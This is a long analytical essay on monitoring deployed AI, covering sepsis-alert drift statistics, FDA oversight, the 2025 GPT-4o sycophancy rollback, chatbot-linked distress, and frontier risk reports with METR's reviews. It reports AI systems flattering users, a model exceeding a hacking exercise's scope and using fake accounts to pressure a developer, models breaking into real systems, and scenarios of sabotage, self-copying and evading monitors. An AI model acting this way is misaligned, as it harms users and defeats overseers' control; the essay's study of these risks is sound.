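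Retraining on the altered records can make a model worse. In the example, only 14% of flagged patients now develop sepsis, so a retrained model could associate their symptoms with low risk and stop flagging them. A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical patient with severe lung failure to whom a model gives a 9% chance of survival. Doctors reserve a form of life support for patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient does not receive it and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts even lower survival for similar patients.

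Version 2 of Epic's model may also have this problem to some extent. All four health systems in the 2026 test had used version 1 for alerts before they tuned version 2 on their own past records, which probably include patients whose treatment version 1 had influenced.

### How slowly a fall in performance becomes visible

Even with perfect records, a hospital needs many cases to distinguish a real decline from chance. Suppose that sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. The standard formula for comparing two periods gives:

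cases in each period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If 7 in 100 patients have sepsis, as in the 2021 Michigan study, the hospital needs about 4,100 patients in each period. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take nearly 1,100 sepsis cases in each period.

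Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 100 to 200 cases. That may be enough for a rough estimate of accuracy, but with 100 cases in each period, a hospital would detect the fall from 80% to 70% only about 38% of the time.

Each subgroup that a hospital checks separately needs another 290 cases per period. The next table uses case counts from the recent tests of version 2 to show how long it takes to collect them:

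| Patients | Sepsis cases | Time to reach 290 |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, all | 1,345 in 4 months | 26 days |
| Michigan, Black patients | 137 in 4 months | 8.5 months |
| Michigan, Asian patients | 32 in 4 months | 3 years |
| Two small Mass General Brigham hospitals combined | 102 in 5.5 months | 16 months |

If the model became less accurate for Asian patients at Michigan, the hospital could therefore need three years of cases after the change to confirm the decline. Staff are unlikely to notice it sooner from their own experience. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes an intensive care model trained on records from 2008–2010. In 2017–2019, for every 100 patients, it missed about one more sepsis case and produced seven more false alarms.

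Hospitals can get an earlier warning from data that don't depend on confirmed cases. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system for a model that predicts deaths at seven Toronto hospitals. The system compares the model's inputs from the latest 14 days with older data. At one hospital, it detected changes in the number of orders for two blood tests, after which the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. But some changes in the inputs are harmless, and a system like this could miss a change in risk among patients with the same inputs, like the one in heart surgery.

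### What US regulators can see after approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices in the US, including many AI programs, but hospitals adopted Epic's model without FDA authorisation. US law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions from device regulation. In 2022 the FDA issued guidance saying that sepsis alert software counts as a device, yet Epic's model stayed in use. The FDA's methods for monitoring devices are therefore more informative about other medical AI than about this model.

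A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation to make a significant change to a device. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA approves specified changes in advance. According to the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will test them and what risks they bring. A manufacturer could, for instance, retrain a model every year and release the new version only if it passed a fixed test.

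Such a plan makes drift easier to correct once it has been detected. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, gives an example in which a model is reviewed quarterly and validated again if the frequency of the outcome shifts by more than 10% or the AUROC falls below 0.72. EuroSCORE would have passed the AUROC test throughout, so it is important that the reviews also compare predicted with actual risk. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for surveillance after deployment.

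Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause them. Babic and colleagues found 943 such reports for 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023, most of them about a handful of products. Like the few complaints in New York City and Amsterdam, this low number is weak evidence that problems are rare, because staff may never connect a patient's death with an alert that failed to appear. The reports also don't show how often people use a device, so ten failures could have occurred in a hundred uses or a million. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence*, a review of research on medical devices in general, adds that many incidents go unreported and that warning signs emerge late. Nobody could report a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% as an incident, because each missed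 case looks like the ones the model always missed.

Recalls mostly reveal faults other than drift. In "Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices" (2025), Lee and colleagues counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 authorised AI devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Many of these faults probably existed at launch, when better testing might have found them. The study can't show how common drift is, because a company won't recall a device over a decline that nobody has measured.

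The FDA has begun to look for better data. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a closer look. In January 2026 it began accepting statements of interest for TEMPO, a pilot for digital devices that help treat chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Participating companies may supply certain devices before authorisation if they collect data on real-world performance and share them with the FDA. The request for comments did not require any monitoring, and the pilot does not cover hospital alerts.

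### Can a small hospital afford continuous monitoring?

*From Algorithm to Bedside* describes monitoring as essential but "rarely funded and even more rarely mandated". Many hospitals don't even do an initial local test. Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked for bias.

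There is a strong case for continuous monitoring at a large hospital like Michigan's, which can collect enough cases in a month and employs people who can analyse them. A small hospital would spend more on each analysis and wait much longer for the result. If the two small Mass General Brigham hospitals had equal numbers of cases, either one alone would need about five years to collect 290 cases before a change and 290 after it, and Epic might well have replaced the model by then. If a doctor took 20 minutes to confirm each case, the work would take more than 190 hours, and the hospital would probably help more patients by spending that time on care.

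Pooling the data would be much faster, since twenty hospitals of that size could collect 290 cases in about seven weeks. Epic supplies the same software to all its customers, so it is better placed than any one of them to organise this. However, pooled figures would mainly reveal faults that affect many hospitals, such as a bad software update, and could hide a problem in one hospital's laboratory. The wide range of thresholds in the 2026 test suggests that local differences matter.

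A small hospital can look for local problems without much statistics. A weekly count of alerts takes almost no work, and it would have revealed the surge of spring 2020. With about 110 sepsis cases a year and a sensitivity of 60%, the alert would miss about 44 cases a year, few enough for a nurse to read every file and look for a common cause. Someone also needs the authority to pause the alert, as Michigan did. A hospital that can't do these things should consider doing without the alert, because every false alarm takes staff away from other patients.

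## ChatGPT in 2025: monitoring effects on users and society

A small hospital may wait years for enough cases to judge its sepsis alert, whereas OpenAI, the US company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, has hundreds of millions of users a week and can quickly measure how they respond to a change. Even so, in April 2025 it released an update that looked good in its own figures and had to withdraw it within days. The figures measured whether people liked the answers, which is a poor guide to whether the answers were good for them.

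### How the April update reached users

On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential.

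The sycophancy arose in training. In a stage called reinforcement learning, a model answers prompts, several *reward signals* rate the answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and made other changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

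Suppose, for example, that a user asks whether to quit a steady job to sell candles. An honest answer might score 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer might score 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of primary signal and user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

With the second set of weights, training favours flattery, although nobody decided that it should.

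OpenAI had four kinds of check before launch:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly malicious use, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Good enough to proceed |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Small-scale user trial | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users liked it |

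None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that trial users were also more likely to return to this version daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it validated users too readily and did too much to keep them talking. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the trial results, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

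The trial was a weak check on this fault because it relied on users' immediate approval, as the new reward signal did. The testers were the more independent source of evidence. A small trial would also have been a poor way to find rare harms. If 0.07% of 10,000 participants showed signs of a mental health emergency, that would be seven people, and they could not be identified from thumbs-up ratings.

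### The rollback and the new launch rules

Users began complaining at once, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback solved only part of the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept that version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. It remained the default until August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, a less flattering model.

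In its first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its longer account of 2 May announced several changes to launches:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if the trial figures are good.
- The launch process includes tests for sycophancy.
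- Testers' judgement counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The first change matters most, but it depends on managers being willing to overrule good usage figures. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A tester who says only that a model feels wrong is in a weak position against a target like that. A stricter rule might help. For example, a written objection could delay the launch until someone has designed and run a test for the specific complaint.

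### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Harm that develops over months of conversation is harder to spot than the April flattery, which was obvious from single answers. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. At the time, OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not for signs of psychological distress.

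It published estimates for three kinds of distress on 27 October, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people in this table assume 800 million weekly users, the figure that Hill and Valentino-DeVries give:

| Signs in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
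| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added up because some people appear in more than one. The figures also cover a single week, so the number over a year would be higher unless the same people showed these signs every week.

The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Somebody who is already suicidal may turn to a chatbot, and the conversation may help, do harm or make no difference. To separate these possibilities, OpenAI would need a comparison group, such as similar people who don't use chatbots. General surveys are a poor substitute. More than 1% of US adults report having made a suicide plan in the past year, but a survey answer about a whole year is not comparable with one week of chat messages. OpenAI also can't easily compare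 the same users over time, because it wasn't looking for distress before. The estimates date from after GPT-5's release, so they provide little information about the earlier, more flattering versions.

False detections are a further difficulty. OpenAI acknowledges that its system must tolerate some of them in order to find enough real cases, but its announcement gives no error rates. Two imaginary detectors, each checking a million users, show how much this matters:

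| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Users with real signs | 300 | 840 |
| Real cases found (80%) | 240 | 672 |
| Other users wrongly flagged | 460 | 28 |
| Total flagged | 700 (0.07%) | 700 (0.07%) |

Detector A correctly classifies more than 99.9% of unaffected users, but two thirds of its flags are wrong. The published figure of 0.07% could therefore be more than twice the true share or somewhat below it. Even a correct flag indicates only that a sign appeared in the user's text, since nobody has examined the user.

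OpenAI also reported that its October update reduced unsatisfactory answers in these conversations by 65% to 80%. Clinicians who compared responses to difficult prompts found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than with GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. These results are good evidence that the answers improved, but they don't measure how the users fared afterwards.

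Tests of single answers can also miss risks that build up over time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 paper on chatbot safety, describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and argues for assessing whole conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations, and in October it reported over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI says it has since tested "safety summaries" as a way to recognise risks that only become clear over time. The summaries focus on self-harm and harm to others, so emotional dependence may still go unnoticed.

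### Does heavy use cause harm?

The largest experiment was a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

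However, the researchers did not randomise how long people used the chatbot, so some participants may have chatted more because they were lonely that month. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so the study can't show what happens to people who talk to ChatGPT for hours a day.

The study gave the safety researchers the idea of suggesting a break to people in very long sessions. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a version of the newspaper investigation, reports that some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI did not adopt the idea until months later. The employees' concern about the evidence was reasonable, but a reminder costs little and is easy to remove, so it needed less proof than an expensive safeguard would.

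*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial that did randomise chatbot use. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. The trial provides better evidence about cause, but only for average effects over three weeks. A harm that affects 7 people in 10,000 would most likely have affected nobody in the trial.

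For longer periods, researchers have only observational data. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and continued heavy use was associated with slightly lower well-being. Spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of this association. But the second survey measured in-person contact and well-being at the same time, so unhappiness may have led people to withdraw and chat more. Nearly two thirds of the original participants also dropped out, and they may have differed from those who stayed.

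Hospital records are more informative about severe harm. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a 2026 study, searched Vanderbilt University Medical Center records from December 2022 to April 2026 for mentions of AI. The researchers judged that 28 patients had "AI psychosis", which is not an established diagnosis. Seventeen were in their first psychotic episode. In 18 cases, the chatbot had mainly reinforced distorted ideas the patient already had. Most cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but many more people were using chatbots by then, so the timing is weak evidence that the model contributed to them.

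Danish researchers searched over ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, according to PsyPost. They identified 38 patients with apparently harmful effects, most often delusions, suicidality and self-harm. The search could miss patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Neuroscience News that greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise in notes mentioning chatbots, but that far more cases have likely gone undetected.

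*The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, concludes that such cases can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford hope to learn more from patients' chat logs, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Dated logs could show whether a delusion appeared before heavy use began. The evidence so far is consistent with a small average effect and serious harm to a few vulnerable people, but neither is certain.

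Several families have sued OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued that August. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT had sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it had also discouraged him from telling his family and given him instructions for a noose. By November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide in 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Lawsuits can reveal conversations and company documents that researchers never see, but they can't show how common such harm is because they begin with the worst cases.

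### NIST's report on monitoring

OpenAI's difficulties are common in the industry. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report published in March, collected practitioners' views on what makes monitoring hard. NIST held three workshops in 2025, with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of its AI consortium. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted comments from the workshops and passages from the papers into six categories. The examples in this table apply them to a chatbot:

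| Category | What organisations monitor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Medical answers become less accurate after an update |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Replies slow down in the evening |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | The chatbot flatters users |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | A user tricks it into explaining how to make a weapon |
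| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Children use a service meant for adults |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide effects on human flourishing | Millions of people see their friends less |

The report identifies problems that practitioners recognise, but it doesn't measure how common they are or test any solutions. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues think could mean that researchers have neglected the subject. Participants asked how to monitor sycophancy and mentioned Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people use it as a target. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in training is a good example of this.

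Large-scale impacts are probably the hardest of the categories to measure, though Rao and colleagues don't rank them by difficulty. There is no agreed measure of human flourishing, and the harm may be too small to notice in any one person. If 100 million people each spent three minutes less a day with friends and family, they would lose five million hours a day in total, yet hardly anyone would report it. It wouldn't show up in chat logs either, because they contain only what people type. Many other things, such as housing costs and working hours, also affect how often people meet.

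The report also limits its scope to the AI system and the components it directly interacts with, excluding society-wide indicators and broader economic trends. This makes the subject manageable, but a general decline in social contact would appear in those society-wide indicators, so a company that monitored all six categories could still miss it. Public health agencies and statistical offices are better placed to look for such a decline, for example by adding questions about chatbots to their regular surveys.

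### What incident databases can show

AI incident databases collect cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. An entry typically describes what happened, which system was involved and who was harmed, with links to press reports. Rao and colleagues list three: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. These databases help assessors discover kinds of harm they might not have considered, such as a chatbot encouraging a delusion.

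Like the FDA's reports on medical devices, they don't record how often people use a product, so they can't give a rate:

rate = number of incidents ÷ number of uses

If a database lists 50 incidents for a chatbot with 800 million users and five for one with 10 million, the first has ten times as many incidents, but the second has eight times as many per user (0.5 per million compared with 0.06). Comparing incident counts over time can mislead in the same way when the number of users grows. ChatGPT went from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to 800 million that autumn, so a 60% rise in incidents would have left the rate per user unchanged.

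The count of incidents is unreliable too. Each database has its own criteria, and workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The newspaper investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died, but a different team of reporters might have found 20 or 200. Mandatory reports, like those the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems, could make the count more complete, but providers would still have to supply figures on use.

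### Should companies read conversations to find harm?

The most direct way to find people in danger is to examine what they write. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems scan for possible violations of the company's rules and trained staff review the flagged material. OpenAI informs the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, and may notify parents if a teenager with a linked account appears to be in acute distress. According to its alignment blog, OpenAI also uses AI models to review millions of conversations for problems that its rules may not cover.

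The case for reviewing conversations is strong when a life is at stake. It is hard to defend a company that does nothing when its software detects a suicide plan, particularly if the software also helped with the plan. Reviewing conversations can also reveal harms that no survey would have covered.

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. A former reviewer likened reading users' chats to reading their diaries, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. A false alarm could send police to the home of somebody writing a crime novel. If users expect someone to read their chats, those in the greatest distress may stop confiding in the chatbot, and some of them may have nobody else to talk to. The company would then record less distress even though users were just as distressed as before.

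Human review is also difficult at this scale. If staff spent five minutes on each of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a week, the work would take 100,000 hours, enough to occupy 2,500 full-time employees. The Pulitzer Center describes a tiny team that could not keep up. Most of the sorting therefore has to be automated, which produces false detections.

Aggregate methods offer a compromise between monitoring and privacy. With Clio, a tool from Anthropic, an AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups similar summaries. Analysts see each group's description and size instead of individual chats. For example, they could learn that many users ask for help with loneliness late at night without learning who those users are.

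This protects users from curious employees, though software still processes every conversation. It also loses detail. A tool that hides any group with fewer than 1,000 users would hide a dangerous pattern among 40 users. As Rao and colleagues note, Clio's developers acknowledge that it can't reliably determine what users intend or observe the full effects on society. An aggregate method also can't get help to people in danger, because it deliberately conceals who they are.

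It seems reasonable to use aggregate methods to assess the product and to reserve human reading for signs of immediate danger, provided users know about it and outsiders can check how often the flags are wrong. Neither method establishes cause. To investigate that without reading more conversations, OpenAI could randomly give consenting users either the normal version or one with an extra safeguard, such as earlier break reminders, and compare the two groups after six months. Detecting a fall from 0.15% to 0.12% in the share of users with signs of suicidal planning would require about 235,000 people in each group, according to the formula used for the sepsis alert. Detection errors would raise that number, but even ten times as many people would be less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

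## Frontier model risk reports and their outside review

OpenAI could study ChatGPT's effects because hundreds of millions of people already used it. Developers of the most capable models, known as *frontier models*, also try to assess harms that have never happened, such as an AI system escaping human control and causing mass deaths. Nobody can calculate a rate for such events, so developers publish risk reports arguing that a catastrophe is unlikely, and outside reviewers examine the argument.

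### Why a general-purpose model is harder to assess

Companies build general-purpose models into many different products, so the developer of such a model can't say what it will be used for or whom it will affect, as the provider of a credit-scoring tool can. One customer may use the model to write letters and another to look for flaws in a power company's software. Assessors therefore begin with the model's abilities and ask which of them could lead to severe harm.

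Frontier developers also use their models before release, to write code and run experiments, and some models are never released. In August 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which it described as somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 model. An assessment done just before launch would come too late for the first months of internal use, and Model 2 would never get one. To cover internal use, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran a pilot assessment of the AI *agents* (systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision) in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot.

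Testing an AI model can itself cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's general-release models. In one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

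A model's abilities can also grow after training. For example, a model that only writes text can make bank transfers once it is connected to payment software. Customers can add a search engine, a longer memory or a hundred cooperating copies without altering the model. A test result therefore applies to a model with particular tools, and the test needs repeating when the tools change.

### The EU's Code of Practice

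The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk and follows them through their life cycle:

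| Step | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Identify | Always considers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Also looks for others, including risks to fundamental rights |
| Analyse | Tests the model, describes how harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity |
| Accept or reject | Compares the results with criteria it set in advance, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, adds safeguards or restricts, delays or withdraws the model |
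| Monitor | Follows the model in use and repeats lighter tests at points it chose beforehand, for example when the model gets new tools |
| Report | Sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, keeps it up to date, and reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result, but each developer writes its own criteria. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. The Act applies these duties to models on the EU market, so it is doubtful that they cover a model like Model 2, which a company keeps for its own research.

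### Three US state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue:

| | California (since January 2026) | New York (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer publishes | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
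| Who checks | The attorney general can sue; no compulsory audit | A new office in the state's financial regulator; no compulsory audit |

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). The usefulness of these audits will depend largely on whether auditors can criticise a weak framework or only check that the company followed it.

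California's law is unusual because it also covers models that a developer uses only internally. Developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use to the state, but the public doesn't see these summaries. Companies' own rules may be looser. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a critic's complaint that the framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance contains nothing binding about internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility.

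### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 14 August and covers the company's models up to 15 July. It assesses three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment assessment is the most fully argued.

A model is *misaligned* in a given situation if its internal processing could influence its behavior in a way that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Honest mistakes don't count. Anthropic lists eight ways misalignment could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, a model could sabotage safety research, hide flaws in code to help later models, or copy itself to computers outside the company.

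The report divides the risk into three parts: misalignment the company knows about, unknown misalignment that would show in a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each part:

risk = probability of the misalignment × expected harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

Anthropic then argues that each part is small. These are its main claims:

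| Claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Models probably can't do much covertly | Tests of how well they reason without writing it down and disguise their actions | A model that recognised the test could hide its ability |
| Widespread hidden misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, a review of the real training, and behavioural tests | Most of it is hard for outsiders to check |
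| Misalignment limited to certain situations would do little expected harm | Mostly experience | Tests may not include those situations |
| Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe | Monitoring of internal use, restricted computing environments and code review | Monitoring has missed real incidents |
| The eight pathways are enough to consider | An analysis of possible threats | The real danger may be a ninth |

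In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, stresses the last weakness. A company that chooses eight scenarios and prepares for each has learned little about how it would cope with a surprise. Mowshowitz also doubts Anthropic's claim that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to stop widespread hidden misalignment, since the company would already have failed to detect it.

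Together, the claims would support a rating of "very low", the rating Anthropic gave in February. This time it chose "low" because it had become less certain. That is a sensible use of ratings, but they aren't measurements, and nobody can calculate how much uncertainty separates the two.

Anthropic's own records give a mixed picture of its monitoring. During hacking tests, the company told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. A search of about 141,000 records found three such incidents, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The search had overlooked some records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting material for METR. It then scanned 481 million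 records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

The wider scan is fairly good evidence that there were few such break-ins. It is much weaker evidence that monitoring would prevent one, because about seven months passed before anyone noticed the January incident. Safeguards can also be missing where everyone assumes they are on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, software meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats. Anthropic disclosed this gap itself in the August report, and Mowshowitz credits it for publishing embarrassing facts it could have left out.

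### Why METR accepted the conclusion but not the argument

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples omitted from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

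A reviewer can reject an argument but accept its conclusion if they know a better argument for it. METR had done this in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey, and METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own later tests supported the conclusion and there was no public report of the model automating a field of research.

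Some arguments stop working as models improve, so it matters which one supports the conclusion. Suppose nobody knows whether the chance of serious hidden misalignment is 1% or 20%. The next table multiplies each figure by the chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards. All the numbers are invented.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a misaligned model could do it | 0.1% | 10% |
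| Risk if misalignment has a 1% chance | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Risk if misalignment has a 20% chance | 0.02% | 2% |

Assessors who disagree completely about misalignment can still agree that the weaker model's risk is low. For the stronger model, they disagree over whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in fifty. Resolving that disagreement requires good evidence about misalignment or safeguards, and METR found the available evidence inadequate.

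Capability is also becoming harder to measure. Before Mythos 5 came out in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it seemed to fit the existing trend. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR was finding it harder to measure how well public models could do AI research.

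The same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had reworded that threshold in the August report. There can be good reasons to revise a threshold as knowledge improves, but a company that does so as its models approach it invites suspicion that it is changing the threshold to avoid crossing it. According to the critic Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic has also dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about the risks.

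A risk report that relies on a model's limited capabilities should specify when its conclusion would no longer hold. Anthropic could name the test results at which it could no longer argue that a model is too weak to cause the harm in question, and the other evidence it would need by then. METR could then check whether a model had reached that point instead of reassessing the whole argument.

### Models that recognise tests

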